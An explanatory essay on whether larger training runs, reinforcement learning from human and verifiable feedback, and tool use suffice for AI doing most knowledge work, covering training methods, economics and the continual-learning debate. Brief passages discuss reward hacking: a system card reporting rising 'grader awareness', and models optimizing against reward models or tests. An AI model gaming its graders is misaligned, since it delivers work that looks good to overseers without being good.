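# Are scaling laws and reinforcement learning from feedback enough for AI that can do most knowledge work?

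## The claim and the training methods behind it

Knowledge work is paid work whose main product is information, such as accounts, contracts, software, reports and advice. Large language models, programs that generate text one fragment at a time, already do some of it. Researchers disagree about how much more these models can do without a new scientific discovery. Some think that "present methods", meaning larger training runs, reinforcement learning from feedback and access to software tools, will together be enough to produce AI that can do most knowledge work.

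### Tasks, projects and jobs

"Most knowledge work" can mean most tasks, most projects or most jobs. A task is a bounded piece of work with clear inputs, such as the hour a finance analyst might spend reconciling travel expenses. The monthly budget report is a project, a series of tasks that requires someone to notice which figures are missing and decide when the report is finished. The analyst's job is all of their projects plus the knowledge and responsibilities that span them, such as knowing which department always reports late and answering for mistakes.

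An AI could do most of the tasks and still fail at most of the projects, because errors accumulate. If a report takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time but can't correct its mistakes, the whole report will be right only about 54% of the time. Going from projects to whole jobs requires another inference. A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to judge whether AI could do their own job by picking three tasks that people there had done and spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI systems to do it unaided. The results are evidence about those three tasks, but they don't establish how much of the job the tasks make up.

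In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is the time between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that does half of them, and he gives a 50% chance that it will last less than ten years. The claim about present methods concerns the start of this gap, when AI could do the jobs.

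This definition is still ambiguous. In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader asked whether the 90% refers to individual jobs or types of job. An AI that could replace workers in a few very common occupations might score well on the first count but badly on the second. Another reader asked whether plumbing, which takes a lot of knowledge but also physical work in tight spaces, is knowledge work.

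OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which appears to include physical work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that deciding what counts as economically valuable is a value judgement. These ambiguities affect claims about the present as well as forecasts. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition.

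The claim also varies in how much it allows methods to change. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the strict version in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that even if progress in algorithms stalls, the current ones are enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. A looser version allows ordinary engineering improvements, such as longer memory within a session, more practice problems and better software around the model.

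It is hard to say where engineering stops and a new idea begins. Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, wrote in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects, June 2025) that adding more data and domains to existing training needs no major algorithmic breakthrough. Lambert thought that training on whole tasks that take hours or days to yield a result would need "major discoveries and infrastructure improvements". A supporter of the looser version of the claim would call some of that engineering. What counts as "present" has also changed, since a version of the claim written in 2023 would have left out the training stage that drove most of the progress of 2025.

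### Pretraining

A model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are initially random. Developers feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. As developers add compute and data, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve.

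OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, from web pages, source code, reference works, private datasets and synthetic material that earlier models generated. After the general run, developers often train the model further on more specialised data with the same objective, a stage that Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls by its usual name, "mid-training".

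Training a network to predict text also teaches it a broad range of other skills, because they make the text easier to predict. A network that can add is better at predicting the last line of a set of accounts, and one that can represent what a customer wanted is better at predicting the reply to their complaint. But the objective is still to continue text, so a model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both occur on web pages.

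### Feedback from people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts and adjusting it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's preferences. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the method in 2017 for simple simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's GPT-3, and named the resulting model InstructGPT.

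About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This step is supervised fine-tuning. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its loss on each pair is

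−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer the contractor preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, σ gives 0.88, the implied probability that a person would prefer it, and the loss is a small 0.13. If the preferred answer scores two points lower, the loss is 2.1, and training pushes the two scores the other way.

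In the last step nobody labelled anything. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an RL algorithm adjusted the weights to raise

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives to it. The second term, scaled by β, penalises the model for drifting away from the imitation-trained one. It is there because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and a model that optimises hard against it can produce answers that score well but that people would dislike.

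Fine-tuning had a large effect for so little data. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data, so some of what it learned generalized.

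Human preferences were a limited training signal. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted their choices about as often. RLHF of this kind makes a model follow instructions and write what readers like. When readers cannot tell whether a spreadsheet is correct, their preferences provide no information about its correctness.

### Feedback from checks and from other models

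In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) listed the standard training stages at the start of that year as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. He named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the major addition since. In RLVR, a program scores the model's output by running code against a test or comparing a final number with the known answer.

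One common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it in the failed ones, roughly in proportion to those gaps. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If all eight attempts fail, however, the gaps are zero and the model learns nothing. RLVR therefore depends on pretraining to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally. As Douglas told Patel, the model has to be able to discover the sparse reward for itself.

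OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, says that the company's reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and that they learn through RL to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Karpathy noted that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are short stages that take little computation, whereas training against an objective check can run much longer. RLVR gave so much capability per dollar that labs used compute for it that they had meant for pretraining. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted, Karpathy attributed most of 2025's progress to longer RL runs on models of about the same size.

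Karpathy also called these rewards "non-gameable", which goes too far. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that "grader awareness" in coding environments increased during training. A model that represents how its work will be scored can optimize for the score instead of the quality of the work, though it is not necessarily cheating.

The larger difficulty is that most office work has no test to pass. Raschka observed that developers were applying RLVR mainly to mathematics and code at the end of 2025. For other work, they can use a second AI model as the grader. Typically an expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "explains every variance above 5%", and the grading model marks an answer against each criterion and adds up the points. Researchers have been working on this method intensively in 2026, in papers such as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward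 Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) and *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026).

Developers mix these sources. For its model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain, including mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. It trained each expert with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, using rewards based on what counts as success in that domain. It then trained one final model to reproduce the behaviour of all the experts. Some feedback still comes from people, such as the crowd workers Anthropic pays to select the answers they prefer.

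"Feedback" now covers human preferences, AI graders and automatic checks, and today's claim about knowledge work rests more on the graders and checks than on the RLHF of 2022. People still write the rubrics and decide whether the graders mark sensibly. Lambert, at Interconnects, expected RL to move from human preferences to verifiable rewards and then back to human preferences, because long research reports and much programming work can have several workable solutions, and choosing among them is a matter of taste.

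### The tool loop, and a budget report

A trained model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions, memory and tools. The model writes a request in a set format, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. An agent is a model that runs in this loop until its output marks the task as done.

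Suppose a manager asks an agent for October's budget report. The agent's first output is a request to search the mailbox, and the harness returns eleven emails from heads of department. The agent then opens the accounting spreadsheet and writes a short program to compare it with the emails. The totals differ by €5,400 because Facilities reported €48,200 and the ledger has €42,800. The agent looks up the invoices, finds that somebody swapped two digits in the ledger, and marks the correction. It then drafts a page of commentary, runs the totals again and stops.

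Each ingredient contributes to this run. Pretraining supplies knowledge that people have written down many times, such as the bookkeepers' rule that a difference divisible by nine often means swapped digits. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF are why the model does what the manager asked and keeps to the one-page format. RLVR reinforces the habit of checking the invoices and then recalculating, because attempts that include such steps pass more tests. Rubric grading applies to the commentary, because no program can tell whether the explanation of an overspend is the one the manager needs. The harness provides the mailbox and the ledger, without which the model couldn't do the task. If an email mentions that marketing's figures exclude tax, the agent can apply that for the rest of the session through in-context learning. This doesn't change its weights, so the agent won't have the information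 next month unless the harness saved a note.

Developers train for this loop directly. OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on tasks that required a browser and the programming language Python, using the same RL methods it had used for mathematics and code. In mid-2025, Lambert suggested at Interconnects that such training makes a model more reliable at the individual steps, while prompting and longer running time assemble the steps into a project. If so, the lab has trained the agent to reconcile and to search, but has never scored it on the budget report as a whole. Labs have since focused more directly on office work. The blog 4o4-ai quotes OpenAI presenting GPT-5.5 as a model for "creating documents and spreadsheets, and moving across tools to get things done". OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions data that experienced professionals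 helped create to represent real knowledge work.

Some office software has no interface for other programs, but an agent can still operate it by working from images of the screen, moving the pointer and typing as a person would. Anthropic released a trial version of this in 2024, and Fortune (2026) reported in September that it was still not a mainstream way to use a computer.

### Two senses of "mechanical"

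Much of the disagreement over present methods is about whether further gains will come "mechanically", a word people use to mean either predictably or automatically. A gain is predictable if someone can forecast its size by extending a curve fitted to smaller runs or earlier models. It is automatic if it follows from more compute and data, without new ideas or training material made by hand for the purpose. The fall in pretraining loss nearly meets both definitions.

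The reasoning habits that RLVR produced emerged largely on their own and were hard to predict. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as writing that models "spontaneously" developed ways of breaking a problem down and going back over their work. Developers had to build the problems and the checks, but they did not write the strategies, and a forecaster could not have told from a pretraining loss curve which strategies to expect.

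Steady progress on benchmarks can be predictable without being automatic. Alexander's forecast relies on a trend reported by the evaluation group METR, which tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. That length has grown roughly exponentially. The trend reflects everything labs did in those years, including new ideas and a great deal of paid labour. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge likens this to the era of expert systems, when programmers coded specialists' reasoning by hand, and takes the need for it as a sign that the models lack some core ability to learn. The trend could stay smooth for as long as the spending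 grows, and a forecaster could not tell from the trend alone what was sustaining it.

Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps improving from experience, may require something other than scaling or reinforcement learning from feedback. Lambert thought it would take an algorithmic innovation, and the timing of such innovations is hard to predict.

Douglas's strict version of the claim does not depend on automatic gains. Trenton Bricken, his colleague at Anthropic, suggested to Patel that white-collar work would be automated even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", and Douglas agreed that this would be worth the cost, given what employers pay in salaries. In this version, developers have to pay for practice environments, worked examples and graders for each occupation. For budget reports, somebody has to build the mailbox, plant the swapped digits and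 write the rubric.

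## The case that present methods are enough

Supporters of the claim reach it by two routes. Some expect a model that has practised a broad enough mix of tasks to pick up the rest of office work with little extra training. Others think labs can afford to teach each occupation directly, even if nothing carries over from one to the next. Both arguments fit the same outline:

1. Reinforcement learning can bring a model to expert level at a task if the score is reliable and the model sometimes succeeds.
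2. Training can reach most knowledge work, either because skills from scored tasks carry over to the rest or because developers can build scored practice for every common task.
3. A trained model can learn what is particular to an employer from the documents and messages it reads during a session, so it does not have to keep learning after release.
4. Developers can afford all this, because they train a model once and then run as many copies as customers want.

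The case depends mostly on the premise that training can work for most knowledge work. Developers have already shown that RL can produce expert performance in some fields, though in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Douglas said the evidence was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Whether labs can afford the training is mostly a matter of calculation. Learning an employer's ways during a session is also a skill that training has to produce, and it has to work in companies the model has never seen.

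### Generalisation from broad training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has held much the same theory of AI progress since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated the theory and recalled that the document listed seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two normalisation conditions that keep the numbers inside the network stable.

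Amodei leaves clever new techniques off the list because he thinks they matter very little. The RL researcher Rich Sutton took the same view a couple of years later in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". The two objectives that meet Amodei's standard are predicting the next token and reaching a goal, which is what RL rewards. He includes both the subjective rewards of RLHF and the objective rewards of mathematics and coding. He therefore sees the recent growth of RL as a continuation of pretraining, and he said that performance on a wide variety of RL tasks is improving with training in the same regular way.

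Amodei told Patel about two early OpenAI models to explain why he expects skills to carry over. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, on the order of a billion words, and models of that period did not get much better at predicting other writing as they got better at predicting fiction. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it could do things nobody had trained it for. If Amodei gave it a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, which amounts to a rough linear regression.

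He thinks RL is going through the same stages. Labs began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of task. He said Anthropic builds practice environments for variety and doesn't aim to cover every skill. A simulated accounting department would be worth building even if no customer had one like it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* how much variety this might take. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work for AI labs to train on. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues calculate that a lab would need something like 10,000 years of such work to spend as much compute on RL as labs spend on pretraining. If that work came from thousands of different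 environments, they expect the model would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

Their comparison also exposes a weakness in Amodei's analogy. The web already existed when OpenAI wanted varied text, but somebody has to make RL environments. Barnett and colleagues propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. The copy's behaviour can be checked exactly against the original's, and there is plenty of software to copy. But this would mainly give models practice at long, careful programming. They doubt it would be enough to automate all labour, because a skilled programmer is not necessarily competent at management or at planning outside software.

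Douglas and Bricken gave Patel a reason to expect larger models to generalise better. Smaller models have separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones share more concepts across languages. Bricken argued that a model with too few weights has to cram its knowledge in and has less room to form broad generalisations. He compared the roughly 2 trillion weights in a recent Llama model from Meta with the 30 to 300 trillion synapses in a human brain. The language finding is weak evidence about office work, because sharing the concept of "large" between two languages is a much more limited kind of generalisation than transferring skill at auditing to decisions about hiring.

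None of this training teaches a model how a particular company closes its books. For that, Amodei relies on in-context learning, which he compared to learning on the job but called "a little weaker and a little short term". A model can take in a million tokens in one session, which a person would need days or weeks to read. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a coding agent just reads it. Patel objected that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, and said he did not know how many other jobs have one.

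Amodei concluded that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that they would at least get a large part of the way. The phrase refers to AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as people who do digital work. An AI could do most knowledge work without meeting that standard.

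He gave a 90% chance that this AI will exist within ten years, and had a hunch, at about even odds, that it would take only one to three years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to possible disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the rest to doubts about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel.

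He told Patel he was almost sure that AI would manage these too, because models already transfer a substantial amount of skill from checkable tasks to others. The failure he could imagine was partial. Models would master every checkable task and carry much of that skill over to other work, but some work would stay out of reach. For example, an office AI might still explain the accounts badly even if it could reconcile them perfectly.

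Amodei's ten-year forecast of 90% includes cases in which labs solve continual learning, and he saw a good chance that they would do so within a year or two. He didn't give separate odds for present methods without that advance, but they can't be higher than 90%.

### Teaching each occupation directly

The strict version of the claim, which Douglas and Bricken defended, could hold even if models fail to generalise broadly. Bricken asked Patel to suppose that AI progress stalls completely and that models have uneven abilities and no general intelligence. Even then, he said, data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and easy to collect that we should expect AI to automate those tasks within five years, by May 2030. Douglas agreed and considered the expense "trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries at stake, though he did not expect progress in algorithms to stall.

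Patel asked Douglas what data he had in mind. Douglas suggested that if a lab could pretrain on every screen in America, its models would be competent enough to succeed occasionally at much longer RL tasks, so the lab could train them on those. Long tasks can be easier to score than short ones because they end in a result, such as a website that stays up and that people like, or money in a bank account. A lab could then reward the result without grading every step. But some results take a long time to arrive. Douglas conceded that cell growth will limit how fast models improve at biology, but he thought that for many kinds of work labs could run enough attempts in parallel.

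Labs can also use compute in place of people's time. An expert who marks every step of an exercise gives the model more to learn from, but a lab can avoid the expert's fee by letting the model try repeatedly until it earns a reward. In 2025 labs were spending more on compute than on people. As evidence, Douglas compared the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia with the much smaller revenue of Scale AI, which supplies human-made training data.

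Mechanize set out to make a business of this. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised to simulate the full scope of people's jobs, including long tasks without a clear measure of success, coordination with colleagues, and interruptions. Douglas and Patel are investors in the company.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, describe two stages of training. A model first learns from records of professionals doing the job, so that it succeeds often enough to earn some reward. It then practises in environments that developers have built for that occupation. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's servers running. A test that only checks whether the system starts would teach little of this job. The environment also has to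 test whether the system keeps working when one part fails, resists attack and copes with more users. Besiroglu and colleagues think full-time specialists will have to work on such environments for months. Earlier models could learn the basics from labels made by workers paid a few dollars an hour.

Erdil and Mechanize's other founders call the narrowness of today's RL "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They expect richer environments not only to cover more kinds of work but also to produce more general abilities and, eventually, models that can learn from their successes and failures in the real world. Until models can do that, somebody has to simulate each kind of work. The founders also think software engineering may be one of the last white-collar jobs that AI automates completely, because replacing the last engineer would require an AI that can do nearly everything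 a person does at a computer.

Mechanize currently makes software engineering tasks. One engineer spends about a week on each, thinking of a problem, writing automated tests and a rubric, and correcting the grader until it marks fairly. Other companies have started making tasks for other kinds of office work. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a San Francisco startup, pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, in fields like customer support, finance, accounting and human resources. Plato says it checks both the result and how the agent reached it, so that an agent can't score well by gaming the test.

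This work already occupies a lot of people. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker whose company recruits experts for AI training said its network had supplied 2.5 million hours of their time in one quarter, or 10 million hours a year at that rate. The 10,000 years of practice in Barnett and colleagues' estimate come to about 88 million hours. If an hour of practice takes an hour to build, as when an engineer spends a week building a task that would take a person a week to do, this one network would need about nine years. It has competitors (Epoch AI names Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as established data suppliers), so the industry as a whole could plausibly do it much sooner.

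### Paying once for every copy

Present methods are a very inefficient way to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even after pretraining, he writes, each new skill requires at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and rubrics. But he accepts that labs can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still make money, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

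Mercor (2025), which has a financial interest because it sells this kind of data, makes the same point about tax returns. Filing returns is a variable cost that people and businesses pay millions of times over, while teaching a model to file them is a fixed cost.

Epoch AI has put the argument in mathematical form. Let T be the compute used to train a model and I the compute used to run it. Output is then proportional to

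I × T^c

Output rises in proportion to I because twice as many copies do twice as much work. The exponent c measures how much extra training improves every copy, and Epoch AI estimates it at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as productive. By contrast, doubling what a firm spends on one accountant's education improves only that accountant. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because at some point more training stops improving performance at a given job.

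A rough calculation shows how the argument applies to a single occupation. Barnett and colleagues put total pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. An occupation with a thousandth of American pay would earn $18 billion a year, equivalent to 180,000 people earning $100,000 each. If the data and training for this occupation cost $1 billion, that would be 5.6% of its yearly wages, or about 20 days' pay. For comparison, Stanciuc reports that micro1, an AI training company, plans to spend the same amount on company data for its practice environments in general.

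A lab wouldn't collect all those wages, though. Suppose the AI does half of the occupation's work, and the lab charges a tenth of the wages it replaces and spends half of this income running the model. The lab would then clear $450 million a year and recover its $1 billion in a little over two years. If the dataset cost $10 billion, recovery would take 22 years, or about seven if the lab sold to the whole world and the occupation had the same share of pay everywhere. So Douglas is probably right about large occupations, but a tenfold error in the cost of the data would be a serious problem.

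Automating small occupations is harder to justify. If 2,000 people earn $100,000 each, the same assumptions give the lab $5 million a year, so it would take 200 years to recover $1 billion. Labs could skip such occupations and still automate most knowledge work. But large occupations also contain rare tasks. For example, an accountant who specialises in shipping companies may do some work that few other accountants do. Patel describes the labs as betting that much of an analyst's or accountant's work consists of common tasks, though the share varies by job.

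These sums also assume that $1 billion would buy competence. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that a single practice task would soon use $2,400 of compute over its life, and argued that labs should be willing to spend about as much to create it. At a combined $4,800 per task, $1 billion would pay for about 208,000 tasks. Nobody knows whether that is enough to teach a model an occupation, and the size of the wage bill explains only why labs would pay to try.

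Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that labs can reach very high performance without first fixing models' poor sample efficiency. He expects them to combine many partial remedies. They can build many RL environments, spend heavily on compute where feedback is scarce, and train on far more data than any person could use, since every copy of the model benefits. He thinks the difference between how models and people learn is one of degree. A person who notices that a piece of work went badly and does it differently next time may be doing something like an RL update. Models learn less from each attempt and are worse at judging their own work, but he thinks they are improving at both.

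Greenblatt does not hold the strict version of the claim, since he doubts that AI will automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, from September 2025, he was also sceptical of the argument that, because earlier RL runs had used poor environments, good ones would make performance rise quickly.

### What the two arguments predict

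If broad training produces general skill, each new occupation should be cheaper to teach than the last. If the first cost $1 billion, and the cost fell by a fifth each time the number taught doubled, the 128th would cost about $210 million. As the cost kept falling, smaller occupations and the rare tasks within large ones would gradually become affordable to teach.

The coverage argument does not depend on costs falling. If teaching AI each occupation cost $1 billion, 500 occupations would cost $500 billion, less than 3% of what American workers earn in a year. Labs could still make a profit on the large occupations, but they would have little reason to teach it the small ones.

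The arguments also differ about work for which nobody has built a training environment. Amodei's reasoning implies that a broadly trained model will be fairly good at it. If nothing learned in training carries over to other tasks, performance on them should be sharply worse. AI would then take on office work one occupation at a time, beginning where total wages are high and results are easy to score.

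We can't tell which argument is right from how much labs spend on simulated offices, because they would buy many of the same environments in either case. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), says the labs are betting that training on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will generalise, so that a model can keep making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If that fails, labs could still teach models one occupation at a time, but only where they can simulate the work and score the result.

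## The case that AI must learn on the job

In a series of essays between June 2025 and June 2026, Patel accepts that labs can make money from models that learn inefficiently, but he doubts that these models can fill most jobs. He argues that people become useful at work largely by learning there, while a deployed model's weights don't change after release. His argument challenges the premise that a model can learn everything it needs to know about an employer within a session.

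### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy up podcast transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, and he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked, without anyone building practice environments for each part of their work. When he wrote an essay with a model and kept rewriting its paragraphs, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

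Patel compared giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try only once. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Every student is still a beginner, however good the notes become.

In December 2025, Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed why people are worth employing, which is that they can learn how one lab prepares its slides, and then learn the lab's next peculiar task, without anyone building a training pipeline for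 each.

If a technician's job includes 50 tasks specific to one lab, an engineer working at Mechanize's pace of one exercise a week would need about a year to build one for each task, and the exercises might be useless to another lab. When only one customer needs a skill, AI companies can't spread the cost of training over many customers.

Patel also thinks that labs' spending shows what they expect. People don't rehearse every program they might use, so if models could soon learn on the job as people do, labs would have no reason to pay to train them in Excel beforehand. If models won't learn this way soon, he argues, AGI is not imminent. But labs can have good reason to pay for such training even if models will soon learn on the job. Patel himself grants that it makes sense to teach common tools like browsers once, centrally. And if a practice environment pays for itself within a year,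 a lab should buy it even if it expects models to learn on the job in two. The spending is therefore evidence of what labs expect in the near term, but not of what they expect for 2030.

In the June 2025 essay, Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped. He was responding to Bricken's claim that white-collar work would be automated within five years even in that case. Patel expected models to do many subtasks fairly well, but he didn't think more data would let them work as employees.

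The 25% is Patel's judgement of the models of mid-2025, and he didn't derive it from anything. By February 2026, according to the transcript he published, he was telling Amodei that models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips. The improvement presumably came from newer models, because he still had no way to teach them. He was still hiring people to do the work.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Greenblatt agreed that it would be very useful, but doubted that the lack of it was usually the main obstacle. In a comment on Patel's essay, he pointed out that models of the time could not match what a software engineer does in three hours. Nobody learns much about a company in three hours, so something else must have been holding the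 models back. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy for users.

### Sutton's objection

Amodei's theory of progress resembles the one in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but Sutton does not think language models are the right place to start. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that these models mimic people instead of working out what to do. To learn during ordinary life, an agent needs a way to tell whether it did the right thing, and in RL the reward provides this. Sutton said that a model that continues text has no such standard because "there's no right thing to say." He added that it has no real expectation of how the world will respond to it, and that it doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

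Patel replied that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is wrong and start again. He also asked why RL couldn't give language models goals outside mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics mostly involves computing the consequences of known rules, whereas an agent in the real world has to discover the consequences of its actions.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they explained why they don't think simulated practice can replace experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore learn only a rough approximation of the world, which it has to keep adjusting to fit the part it is in. Sutton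 used the interview as an example, saying he cared about what the investors in front of him were thinking and couldn't learn that from synthetic data.

The objection that models have no goals applies more to pretraining than to RLVR, which rewards results. Sutton is right that a deployed model's weights normally don't change when something unexpected happens, but its behaviour can still change for the rest of the session. The big world hypothesis implies that an office worker needs local knowledge, but not that this knowledge must be in the weights, since a well-kept folder of documents might be enough.

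Patel and Sutton also disagree about the remedy. Patel expects developers to add continual learning to language models. Sutton says that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and then lost to people whose methods learn from experience. If he is right, labs will have to replace much of what they have built.

### Context and weights

The budget-report agent can apply the rule that marketing's figures exclude tax after reading a single email, because the email stays in its context. For each token of the email, every layer of the network stores lists of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens.

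This store, the key-value cache, takes up a lot of memory. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel's June 2026 essay, uses Meta's Llama 3 70B as an example. The model has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

That is about 320 KB per token, so a million tokens take roughly 320 GB. The model's 70 billion weights, also at two bytes each, take 140 GB. One customer's million-token session would need more than twice as much memory as the model.

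Training is far more compact. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, and all that it learned from them has to fit in the weights:

(70 billion × 16 bits) / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

The cache thus uses about 35 million times as much space per token. This ratio compares storage, not learning, because a token of email contains far less than 2.6 million bits of useful information. Still, the cache would be large. Patel has suggested that six months of experience might take 10 million to 100 million tokens, which with this model would require 3.2 to 32 terabytes for each AI worker. Newer designs can shrink the cache, and Patel doesn't think the architecture is the main obstacle.

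The rule about marketing's figures is hard to train into the model's weights from one email. A training step on that email is usually too small to teach the rule reliably, and a step large enough to teach it also changes weights that the model needs for other things. Researchers have known since 1989 that training a network on one thing after another can overwrite what it learned first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

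Developers can get around this by pooling data. Cursor, which makes programming software, updates the model behind its Tab feature using data on which suggested edits programmers accept. Patel says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Pooling works here because all the users are teaching the model the same skill. But Javed told Sequoia Capital that he would want to teach his own copy something specific, without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

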